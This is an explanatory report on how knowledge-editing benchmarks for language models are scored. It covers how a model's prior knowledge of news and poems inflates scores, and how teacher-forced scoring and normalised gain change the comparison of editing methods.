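# Synthetic facts in knowledge-editing benchmarks: testing edits on material the model does not already know

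## What knowledge editing is and how its success is scored

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about one fact or one passage of text without retraining it from scratch. Developers want it because facts change after a model's training data end, and because retraining a large model to correct a single error is too expensive. Researchers compare editing methods on benchmarks, which are collections of edits, each with questions that test whether the edit worked.

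Suppose a researcher edits a model to reflect the news that the footballer Lionel Messi has left Paris Saint-Germain and now plays for Inter Miami. The researcher asks which team Messi plays for, the model answers "Inter Miami", and the benchmark records a success. But Messi moved in July 2023, and newspapers widely reported it. If the training data extend past that summer, the model could probably have given the same answer before the edit, and the edit may have changed nothing. The researcher can't tell whether it did without having asked the unedited model the same question.

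In this report, the target model is the model the researcher edits and tests, and the edit target is the answer or passage the model should produce after the edit.

### Facts, edits and long passages

Most papers represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the example of the Space Needle (subject), its location (relation) and Seattle (object). An edit replaces the object, $(s, r, o) \to (s, r, o^*)$, in this case changing Seattle to Paris.

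An edit can overwrite a fact that the model holds or insert one that it lacks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents insertion as filling an empty slot, $(s, r, \emptyset) \to (s, r, o^*)$. If a relation allows several objects, as "sibling" does, insertion adds one and should leave the others in place. Whether an edit overwrites or inserts depends on what the model holds, not on what is true in the world. The Messi edit overwrites a fact in a model that links Messi to Paris, but inserts one in a small model that links him to no club.

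In a third case, the model already holds $o^*$, so there is nothing to edit. Formal definitions exclude this case. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, require the edited model's output on the fact to differ from the original model's. The algorithm in *Aging with GRACE* (2022) takes as input an example that the model currently gets wrong. Meeting these conditions in practice requires checking each edit against each model.

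Much of the knowledge people want to update does not fit in a triple. In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) pair a question with a paragraph, such as an account of a politician's career, and edit the model to reproduce the paragraph. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) extend this to poems, news, computer code and chemistry problems, with edit targets of up to 458 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Each of these edits is a pair $(X, Y)$ of a prompt and a text, so checking a single word is not enough to tell whether the edit succeeded.

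### Methods of editing

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little more on the new fact. Fine-tuning a whole network tends to damage other knowledge, so the variant FT-L trains only one layer. Zhang and colleagues noticed that FT-L uses the prediction at the last token to raise the probability of every token of the answer at once, which is not how language models normally learn. Their variant FT-M trains the same layer with the usual objective on the answer alone. On a set of recent facts from the database Wikidata, the success rate was 56% with FT-L and 100% with FT-M. LoRA, another form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

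Locate-then-edit methods start by looking for the place where the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues ran a model on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", blurred the subject with noise so that the model lost the answer, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. Apart from states just before the output, the decisive ones sat in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of those layers as a lookup table that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$, and rewrites one entry:

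$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

Here $k^*$ represents the subject and $v^*$ the new property. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys already in use and keeps changes to other entries small. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k^* = v^*$, so the edited matrix maps the subject to the new property.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a projection that confines the change to directions that a sample of preserved facts does not use, which in theory leaves those facts unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that AlphaEdit's performance was maintained for up to 3,000 successive edits and degraded after about 5,000.

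Deng and colleagues doubt that knowledge is stored in particular layers. They moved MEMIT's edits to different layers and the success rate hardly changed, which suggests that knowledge is spread through the network. Their method for long passages, UnKE, retrains an entire layer and anchors the edit at the last token of the question, so it doesn't need to locate the subject. AnyEdit keeps the locate-then-edit approach but splits the passage into chunks of 40 or 50 tokens. It edits one internal state per chunk, with the prompt and the earlier chunks as input, so that the model produces the passage in order.

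GRACE is a memory-based method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps a codebook of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. When the model's internal state on a new input falls within a key's radius, GRACE replaces that state with the corresponding value.

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The simplest version introduces the fact with the words "Imagine that". A fuller version, IKE, adds three kinds of worked examples, which *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as "copy" (the new fact itself), "update" (a rephrased question) and "retain" (a similar fact that should stay as it was). Researchers disagree about whether this counts as editing. Deng and colleagues liken it to cheating, since the model only has to read the answer from the prompt. *Towards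 Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the label on the grounds that an in-context edit is meant to override one fact and leave the rest alone, whereas ordinary retrieval adds to what the model knows. A simple in-context baseline got the best results on Cohen and colleagues' benchmark.

### The four standard scores

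Here $f$ is the target model before the edit, $f'$ is the same model after it, and $f'(x)$ is the edited model's answer to question $x$. Each score is an average over many edits, written $\mathbb{E}$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. For the Messi edit, with Marquinhos as a former teammate who stayed in Paris, the questions might be as follows.

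| Score | Formula | Question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x) = o^*\}$ | Which team does Lionel Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Generalisation | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x_e) = o^*\}$ | What is Lionel Messi's current club? | Inter Miami |
| Locality | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x_{loc}) = f(x_{loc})\}$ | Which team does Marquinhos play for? | The same answer as before the edit |
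| Portability | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x_p) = y_p\}$ | In which league does Lionel Messi's team play? | Major League Soccer |

A high efficacy score doesn't show that an edit left other facts intact. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, efficacy reached 100%, but the model then passed only 10% of the tests on neighbouring subjects, against 83% before the edit. It had learned to give the new answer almost everywhere. Damage shows up first among close neighbours, which is why the locality question above is about another Paris player rather than an unrelated fact such as the boiling point of water. Some papers call the locality score "specificity", and it has two versions. Zhang and colleagues compare the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, right or wrong, whereas *EAMET* (2025) counts correct answers.

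*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced portability to test whether an edited model can use a new fact or only repeat the sentence that states it. The questions may replace the subject with an alias ("Leo Messi"), reverse the relation, or combine the edited fact with another, as the league question does. Scores on these questions are usually much lower. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ROME succeeded on 97% of the recent Wikidata facts but 55% of the portability questions.

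A portability score can be low because the model lacks a related fact, even if the edit worked. To name Messi's new league, the model must already have learned that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) includes this condition in its definition of chained questions. A good test therefore needs a model that lacks the edited fact but has learned the facts around it. This requirement is difficult to meet when the edits are about invented people and places.

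The formulas also hide a choice, namely what counts as giving an answer. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compare three procedures:

- Go through the edit target token by token and count how often the correct next token is the model's top choice. The model sees the correct earlier tokens as it goes (researchers call this teacher forcing), so three right out of four scores 0.75 even if the model would never have written the whole answer.
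- Check only whether the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one. Both may be improbable.
- Let the model write freely and search its text for the edit target. This can credit a match that has nothing to do with the question.

The scoring procedure can reverse a ranking of editing methods, so an efficacy figure means little without it. With GPT-J on the CounterFact benchmark, where every edit target is false, MEMIT came first of four methods when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one (87%). It came last under token-by-token scoring (31%) and third when the model had to write the answer out (46%).

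### Scoring long passages

Exact matching breaks down when the edit target is a paragraph, since a model may get everything right in slightly different words. The usual substitute is ROUGE-L, which comes from a package that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the common form of the score is

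$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

and papers usually multiply it by 100. Take as the edit target "Messi joined Inter Miami in July on a free transfer", which has 10 words. Suppose that the edited model writes "In July Messi joined Inter Miami without a fee", which has 9. The longest common subsequence is "Messi joined Inter Miami a", so $L = 5$ and the score is $10/19$, or about 53. Now suppose that it writes "Messi joined Inter Milan in July on a free transfer". Nine of ten words match and the score is 90. The true paraphrase gets 53 and the falsehood gets 90.

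Embedding similarity is meant to reduce this problem. A second, smaller model called a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the score is typically the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts with similar meanings should score close to 1 (or 100) whatever their wording. Deng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compute this similarity with an encoder named all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and report it as "Bert-Score" or "BERT Score". The name is misleading because the original BERTScore matches the two texts token by token and averages over the matches, so its scores are not comparable with theirs.

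Embedding similarity also has a weakness, because two texts on the same subject get similar embeddings even when they disagree. This is probably why an unedited Llama 3 model could score 63 on passages written to contradict what models have learned. A score therefore has to be well above zero before it suggests that an edit worked.

High similarity to the passage, which ROUGE-L measures, does not necessarily show that the model can use the facts in it. Deng and colleagues also broke each passage into short questions. After editing with UnKE, a Llama 2 model reproduced the passages almost word for word, with a ROUGE-L of 98.7, but scored only 42.5 for factual correctness on the short questions. The same model scored around 94 when the passage was in the prompt.

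### Prior knowledge and the pre-edit score

In the table's formulas, locality compares the edited model with the unedited one, but efficacy, generalisation, portability and the similarity scores for long passages use only the edited model, $f'$. A model that could already give every answer before the edit would therefore get full marks on all of these other measures.

Prior knowledge is whatever the target model can produce about the edit target before any edit. Contamination here means the presence of a benchmark's edit targets in the target model's training data. Contamination is the main source of prior knowledge, but either can occur without the other. A model may be unable to reproduce any of a news report that appeared once in its training data. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a model may also guess correctly about a report that was not in its training data.

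The pre-edit score is the unedited model's score on the questions later used to test the edit. It is computed with the same formula and scoring procedure as the post-edit score, except that $f$ replaces $f'$. Suresh and Hariharan report pre-edit scores beside the post-edit ones, and Pohl and colleagues include an unedited model as a baseline.

The pre-edit score matters because a benchmark result is meant to support the causal claim that the model gives the right answer because of the edit and would not have given it otherwise. Deng and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing what a model learned in training from what it learned in the edit. Researchers can check what the model would have answered without the edit by running the unedited model once. In most sciences this kind of comparison is impossible, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

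Prior knowledge too weak to produce a correct answer can still make an edit easier. An unedited model can fail a question while ranking the correct answer a close second, which leaves the edit little to change. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that standard benchmarks understated the difficulty of editing because they often tested answers to which the model already gave a high probability. Jiang and colleagues found that edits with MEMIT tended to fail where the unedited model gave the edit target a low probability, as it typically did for code and mathematics.

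## Why news reports and poems may already be in a model

News reports and poems are convenient passages for testing edits because they are short, complete and easy to find online. That also makes them easy to collect as training data. Whether a model already knows one depends on how often its text or content appeared in the training data and how much of it the model retained.

### How text reaches the training data

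Most training text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined several open training sets and found none with a direct copy of the New York Times archive. The sets still contained Times articles because Common Crawl had saved them.

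Excluding a website from a training set does not keep out copies of its text on other sites. RefinedWeb, a training set made from Common Crawl, excludes Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues found copies of Wikipedia articles in it, taken from other sites. They also took a model trained only on RefinedWeb and tested it on monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and it predicted the versions from around January 2020 best. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly, so a widely copied text can remain in the data many times.

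### What a model retains

Models retain only part of what they are trained on, and they retain it in different ways. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, distinguish three:

- **Verbatim memorisation**: the model reproduces a run of training text exactly. The test is to give it the beginning of the text and see whether it writes the rest.
- **Factual memorisation**: the model reproduces the content of a training text in completely different words. The test is to ask about facts that it has met only in documents.
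- **Stylistic memorisation**: the model reproduces the surface of a training text, such as its formatting or favourite phrases, with different content.

Three kinds of prior knowledge can raise a model's score before it is edited. A model that has memorised a sonnet can recite it, and one that knows the facts of a news story can answer questions about it. Even a model that has learned only how news reports usually sound will write something that partly resembles the edit target.

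In *Hubble*, which provides the best evidence on repetition, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times, at random. Random insertion let them isolate the effect of copying, which is impossible with an ordinary model because often-copied texts also differ from rare ones in other ways. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. A given number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. On some test sets, a single copy raised accuracy. With Wikipedia passages, four copies made the text measurably more probable under the 8-billion-parameter model, but differences in verbatim recall appeared only at 16 copies.

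Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had lost them, but it retained more when they inserted the texts only in the last quarter than when they spread them over the whole run. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) had already found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that verbatim memorisation takes a non-trivial amount of repetition and that models memorise more readily late in training.

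Models remember a fact differently when it is repeated in varied wording than when one text is repeated exactly. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone. Similarly, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned facts about invented events least well from bare structured lists and better from varied documents such as news articles and blog posts.

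### News: the event without the article

News agencies report an event, newspapers reprint or rewrite the reports, and encyclopedias summarise them. The training data therefore contains many accounts of the event in different wordings, most of them with few exact copies. A model is likely to know about the event but be unable to recite most of the articles, which is roughly what researchers have found.

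The main studies of recitation date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) compared three sets of New York Times articles: 99 that the newspaper had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI, 100 arbitrary ones from 2022 or earlier, and 90 published after the models' training had ended. They prompted GPT-4 to reproduce each article and measured the longest unbroken run of matching characters. With one of their prompts, this run averaged 65 characters for the lawsuit articles, 33 for the arbitrary ones and 29 for the unseen ones. The measure therefore barely distinguished arbitrary articles from unseen ones, but it clearly distinguished the lawsuit articles, which other sites had often republished. The 65-character average is probably too low, because the comparison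 left out refusals and responses that OpenAI's filters blocked, which together made up about half of the responses for the lawsuit articles. Embedding similarity did not separate the arbitrary articles (0.63) from the unseen ones (0.65).

Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, also found little recitation. They recovered at least one exact sentence from 73 of 3,723 New York Times articles and 7 of 1,349 Wall Street Journal articles.

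Models do much better on the events themselves. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked several dozen models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and graded each answer from 0 to 2. On average, ten outlets had covered the story behind each question. GPT-4o averaged 1.46 on events up to October 2023, and Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024. A benchmark author who checked only whether a model could recite an article would miss most of this knowledge.

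### Poems: the same words every time

A famous poem appears in the same words in anthologies and on school websites and blogs, so a model is likely to memorise it verbatim. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports that an early study of ChatGPT by Lyra D'Souza and David Mimno found that the best predictor of whether the model had memorised a poem was its inclusion in the 1983 Norton Anthology, a standard university textbook. The paper also cites its authors' earlier estimate that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41% of a curated sample from two large poetry websites.

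Later models recite some poetry almost perfectly. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the poet's name and one line and asked for the next, counting answers with small errors as correct. They used 350 pairs of lines from Shakespeare's sonnets and 438 couplets by Hafez, the fourteenth-century Persian poet. For Hafez, they also ran an easier test that asked models to pick the right line out of three. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 33 in the last column.

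| Model | Shakespeare, next line written | Hafez, next line written | Hafez, next line picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 0.7 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 0.2 | 51.6 |

Fame does not guarantee recall, even within one language. Saadi is about as celebrated as Hafez, yet GPT-5.2 completed only 2.6% of his couplets. The most likely reason is that the training data contained fewer copies of Saadi's work, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Wei and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. When they inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their models memorised both almost equally well, which suggests that fame matters mainly because people copy famous texts.

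Some models have memorised large parts of published books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times as extensively as its authors' worst-case estimates, and that one short passage was enough to start reconstructing a highly memorised book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

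A model can recite a short continuation correctly without having memorized it, because the continuation may be predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it wrote the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memories were good guesses. A line of verse is about as short, so GPT-5.2's 2.6% on Saadi may include some lucky guesses, but guessing can't account for 90% on Shakespeare.

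If a model can't recite a text, that is only weak evidence that the text is new to it. Ahmed and colleagues included a novel from July 2025 as a control, and as expected, no model could continue its opening. None could continue *The Duchess War* (2012) either, although that book is in a collection that developers have widely used for training.

### Why a publication date is a weak guarantee

Using only texts published after the target model's training cutoff helps, but cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI states a mid-2024 cutoff for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's scores on news questions dropped in September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model's answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, modestly in February 2023 and steeply in December 2024, perhaps because its developer added newer text more selectively.

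For most models with a stated cutoff in that comparison, the measured drop came before the stated date. A benchmark author who trusted the stated date for these models would only discard some usable material, which is harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one exception. Its stated cutoff was September 2021, but it retained some knowledge of events up to April 2022, so the author would have treated seven months of partly familiar news as new.

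Some models' cutoffs are hard to find. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen or Z.ai in the sources it examined, but *BioStudyBench* (2026), from the same month, lists the developers' cutoff dates for recent models from all three.

Training stages after pre-training can add newer text. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training data end in September 2025 but whose post-training data run to May 2026. The developer of Grok 4.6 used supplementary data from as late as June 2026. Such models would retain this late text unusually well if the timing results in *Hubble* carry over to them.

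Even a text newer than the cutoff may contain older information. Messi announced his move to Miami in June 2023, weeks before signing, so a model whose training data ended between the two dates could have correctly answered a question about the transfer. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting questions, found that many of its events were already under way when recent models were trained, which inflated those models' scores. Similarly, a poem in a new collection may have appeared in a magazine years earlier. *BioStudyBench* searched for the earliest appearance of each of its biomedical papers and dropped 95 candidates because they had earlier preprints.

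Other new events are predictable. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles and kept a fifth of them after checking by hand. They rejected questions about the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022, which calendars give in advance, and the winner of the 2021 Grand National, which an article from 2022 had mentioned. Even after this filtering, one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through lucky guesses or grading errors.

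Choosing reports by date also protects a benchmark only for a while, because a report that is new to this year's models may be in the training data of next year's. A later section describes the different precaution that Jiang and colleagues took for the news and poetry in their benchmark, EditEverything.

### Material that models do not know, or half know

Real poems and news reports are not always contaminated. A story that one local newspaper printed once would be a single copy among trillions of tokens, and the evidence on repetition suggests that few models could recite it. The stories in *LLMLagBench* had wide coverage, so its scores probably overstate what models know about local events.

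How much news a model already contains also depends on its size. Researchers often test editing methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which contain much less news than the commercial systems. On events before its scores first dropped in March 2023, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.56 out of 2, compared with 1.44 for the 70-billion-parameter version over nearly the same period. Part of the gap may be due to refusals rather than missing knowledge, since the smaller model declined to answer more than half of all the questions.

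Models may partly remember many texts. Gemma 3 27B could write almost none of the Hafez lines but, when given options, picked the right one 52% of the time, well above chance. Training a model to follow instructions may also hide what it has memorised. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of Shakespeare's lines and the instruction-trained version 4.6%, although the two received different prompts. A simple check for prior knowledge would miss half-remembered poems like these, which might be easier to edit into a model than new ones.

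In *CKnowEdit*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built an editing benchmark from real material that a model gets wrong. They collected 11,981 items of Chinese knowledge, including ancient poems, idioms, proverbs and logic puzzles from an online forum. They turned each item into a question for Qwen-7B-Chat and discarded the items it answered correctly. After this filter and a manual review, 1,854 items remained.

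This check tests directly for prior knowledge, and it is sound for Qwen-7B-Chat on the questions asked. But Fang and colleagues then edited four models, and they had run the check on only that one. The other three may already have been able to answer some of the questions. They concede that this may happen with stronger models, and suggest swapping the right and wrong answers in such cases, so that the edit has to teach the model something false.

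The filter also affects the benchmark's difficulty. Edits to ancient poetry had notably poor results, which Fang and colleagues attribute to rare characters and the influence of modern Chinese on the model's predictions. Those features may also be why Qwen-7B-Chat failed on these poems before editing. If so, the low scores apply to poems that are hard for a model to learn, and an edit that inserts an equally unfamiliar but plainly worded poem might succeed more often.

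## How prior knowledge distorts editing scores

Fang and colleagues excluded every question that Qwen-7B-Chat could already answer. Several widely used editing benchmarks keep such questions, so their scores combine the effect of the edits with the model's prior knowledge, though simple arithmetic separates the two.

### The score formula and normalised gain

Suppose that the target model already knows a share $k$ of the facts in a benchmark, and that editing fixes a share $e$ of the rest. If no edit spoils an answer that was already right, the reported score is

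$$S = k + (1-k)e$$

If a model already knows 50 of the 100 facts in a benchmark, a poor method that fixes 10 of the other 50 scores 60%, and a good method that fixes 40 of them scores 90%. Their real success rates on the facts the model didn't know are 20% and 80%. Prior knowledge adds 40 points to the poor method's score but only 10 to the good one's, which halves the gap between them from 60 points to 30. The inflation is $S - e = k(1-e)$, where $S$ is the score, $e$ is the real success rate and $k$ is the share of facts the model already knew, so it shrinks as the method improves.

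When methods are compared on the same model and the same facts, the better one still scores higher, because $S$ rises with $e$. Comparisons across benchmarks or models are less reliable because $k$ varies. A larger model usually already knows more of the facts, so it can seem easier to edit when it only needed less editing.

Solving the formula for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{S-k}{1-k}$$

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edits achieved. With scores in percentages, it is the post-edit score minus the pre-edit score, divided by 100 minus the pre-edit score.

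The result depends on the assumption that edits never make a correct answer wrong. If they do this to a share $b$ of the answers that were already correct, the score is $k(1-b) + (1-k)e$ and the normalised gain is $e - kb/(1-k)$. If the model knew half the facts and editing makes one in ten of those answers wrong, the normalised gain understates the method's success by 10 points. This kind of damage does happen. When Jiang and colleagues edited long passages into Llama 3 with FT-L, the model's answers became less similar to the edit targets than they were before. Researchers can avoid the assumption by reporting how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

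### A worked example with Llama 2

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on three common datasets before and after editing. WikiData-recent contains facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022, and ZsRE is a set of factual questions. WikiBio contains biographies written by GPT-3, and its edits replace false sentences with the corresponding ones from Wikipedia. The scores below are theirs, in percent, and the gains are calculated with the formula.

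| Dataset | Before editing | After FT-L | FT-L gain | After ROME | ROME gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData-recent | 47.40 | 56.30 | 16.9 | 97.37 | 95.0 |
| ZsRE | 37.49 | 53.82 | 26.1 | 96.86 | 95.0 |
| WikiBio | 61.35 | 66.70 | 13.8 | 95.91 | 89.4 |

FT-L's raw score was highest on WikiBio and lowest on ZsRE, but its normalised gain was highest on ZsRE and lowest on WikiBio. It achieved between a seventh and a quarter of the possible improvement on the three datasets, although the post-edit scores alone would suggest that it works more than half the time on each. The correction hardly changes ROME's results, as expected from the formula for a method that fixes nearly everything.

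Llama 2 scored 47% on facts chosen for being recent, possibly because some were old facts that volunteers had added to Wikidata years late. The scoring procedure may also have raised the score, since it gives partial credit for half-right answers.

### Filtering until the pre-edit score is zero

To address this problem, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from questions that the target model had already answered wrongly. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata in September 2024, covering 26 topics from art to technology. They dropped any triple whose subject and relation had more than one object, because a question such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada has many right answers. They then used rules to turn the remaining triples into questions, put these to each of three models, and compared the answers with Wikidata.

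Llama 2 7B failed 12,619 questions, Llama 3 8B failed 13,210 and Mistral 7B failed 14,366. Unlike in Fang and colleagues' benchmark, each model is tested only on questions that it failed itself, using a sample of about 2,000. Pre-edit efficacy is therefore 0 for every model, and post-edit efficacy equals the normalised gain.

Some methods scored much lower on this benchmark. FT-M, which had scored 100, 99.98 and 100 on the three older datasets, fell to around 60 on Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT fell by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues conclude that scores on the older datasets can be a poor guide to how well a method corrects a model's errors.

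### Why a fall from 100 needs another explanation

Removing the questions the model already knew can't by itself explain this fall, because FT-M scored 100% on WikiData-recent. Setting $S = 1$ in the formula gives $(1-k)(1-e) = 0$, so $e = 1$ unless the model already knew everything. FT-M must therefore have fixed every question that Llama 2 had failed, and it would still have scored 100% without the known questions. The new questions must be harder to edit, or the scoring must be stricter, or both.

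Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, provide the best evidence on scoring. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections: real Google searches, trivia questions, and short factual questions written by OpenAI. Like Huang and colleagues, they kept only the questions that each model failed before editing. Llama 2 7B answered about a third of the questions correctly, which left 12,715. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered nearly half correctly.

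They then scored the same edits in two ways. Six methods averaged 96.8% on Llama 2 under the procedure that most editing papers had used, but 38.5% under a procedure closer to ordinary use. FT-M fell from 100% to 61.1%, although the model, questions and edits were the same and the unedited model had failed every question. So the scoring procedure alone can produce a fall as large as the one on HalluEditBench.

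Yang and colleagues identify teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier words as it answers, as the most serious flaw in the older procedure. In one of their examples, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the edit target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model starts with "Beyoncé", which is wrong, but the procedure supplies "BC" and the model continues with "Jean". It then gets "and" wrong, receives the correct word, and continues with "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five words match, so it scores 60%. When the same model writes freely, it names Beyoncé as the writer and scores 0.

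Yang and colleagues changed the procedure one step at a time to see which differences mattered, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below adds one change to the row above it, and the figures are percentages.

| Scoring procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, credit per token | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
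| The model writes freely, up to the length of the edit target | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

For the first three methods, scores drop most in the last row. Teacher forcing gives the model the answer's length as well as its words, and the length affects these scores more. The difference is larger without the instruction. FT-M then scored 100% whether or not the model received the correct words, but only 20.2% once the model had to stop by itself.

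Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Whether these are failed edits depends on the purpose of the test. Neither answer would serve a user well, but the first model has clearly learned the new fact. The 38.5% average therefore measures how usable the edited models are, and probably understates how often the edits inserted the fact. The average also includes two memory-based methods, GRACE at 1.2% and WISE at 21.6%, and would be 52% without them.

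Benchmark difficulty seems to matter less than the scoring procedure, at least in this comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on ZsRE and CounterFact, which they did not filter. Under the realistic procedure, the averages across all three models were 43.8% on ZsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit. The benchmarks differ by up to 17 points, whereas the change of procedure lowered scores by 41 to 57 points.

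### Is 47.40 a measure of prior knowledge?

Llama 2's 47.40% on WikiData-recent was almost certainly measured with teacher forcing too. Huang and colleagues followed Zhang and colleagues' evaluation setup, and their post-edit scores for FT-L, FT-M and ROME match those Zhang and colleagues published. That setup uses EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for running editing methods, whose March 2025 release notes describe its original evaluation as token-level teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues also list Huang and colleagues' paper among those that inherited the practice.

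The 47.40 is therefore an average of credit for tokens, not the percentage of facts that Llama 2 knew. One question in QAEdit asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that doesn't know the answer might still produce "Coppola" after receiving "Horacio", and would get partial credit. The effect is probably strongest on WikiBio, where the edit targets are whole sentences, because a model can predict much of any sentence, including words such as "was" and "the", from grammar alone. This may be why WikiBio has the highest pre-edit score of the three datasets, and the score doesn't show that Llama 2 already knew three-fifths of the missing biographical facts.

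Here, normalised gain is instead the share of the missing token credit that the edits recovered. It removes credit for predictable words as well as for prior knowledge. To estimate prior knowledge alone, a researcher would have to let the unedited model write out its answers and count the fully correct ones.

HalluEditBench probably scores efficacy on whole answers. Its filter compares generated answers, and the models would be unlikely to score exactly 0 before editing if they received credit for single tokens. FT-M's score of about 60 on Llama 2 is also close to the 61.1% that Yang and colleagues measured on the same model without teacher forcing. The questions differ, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

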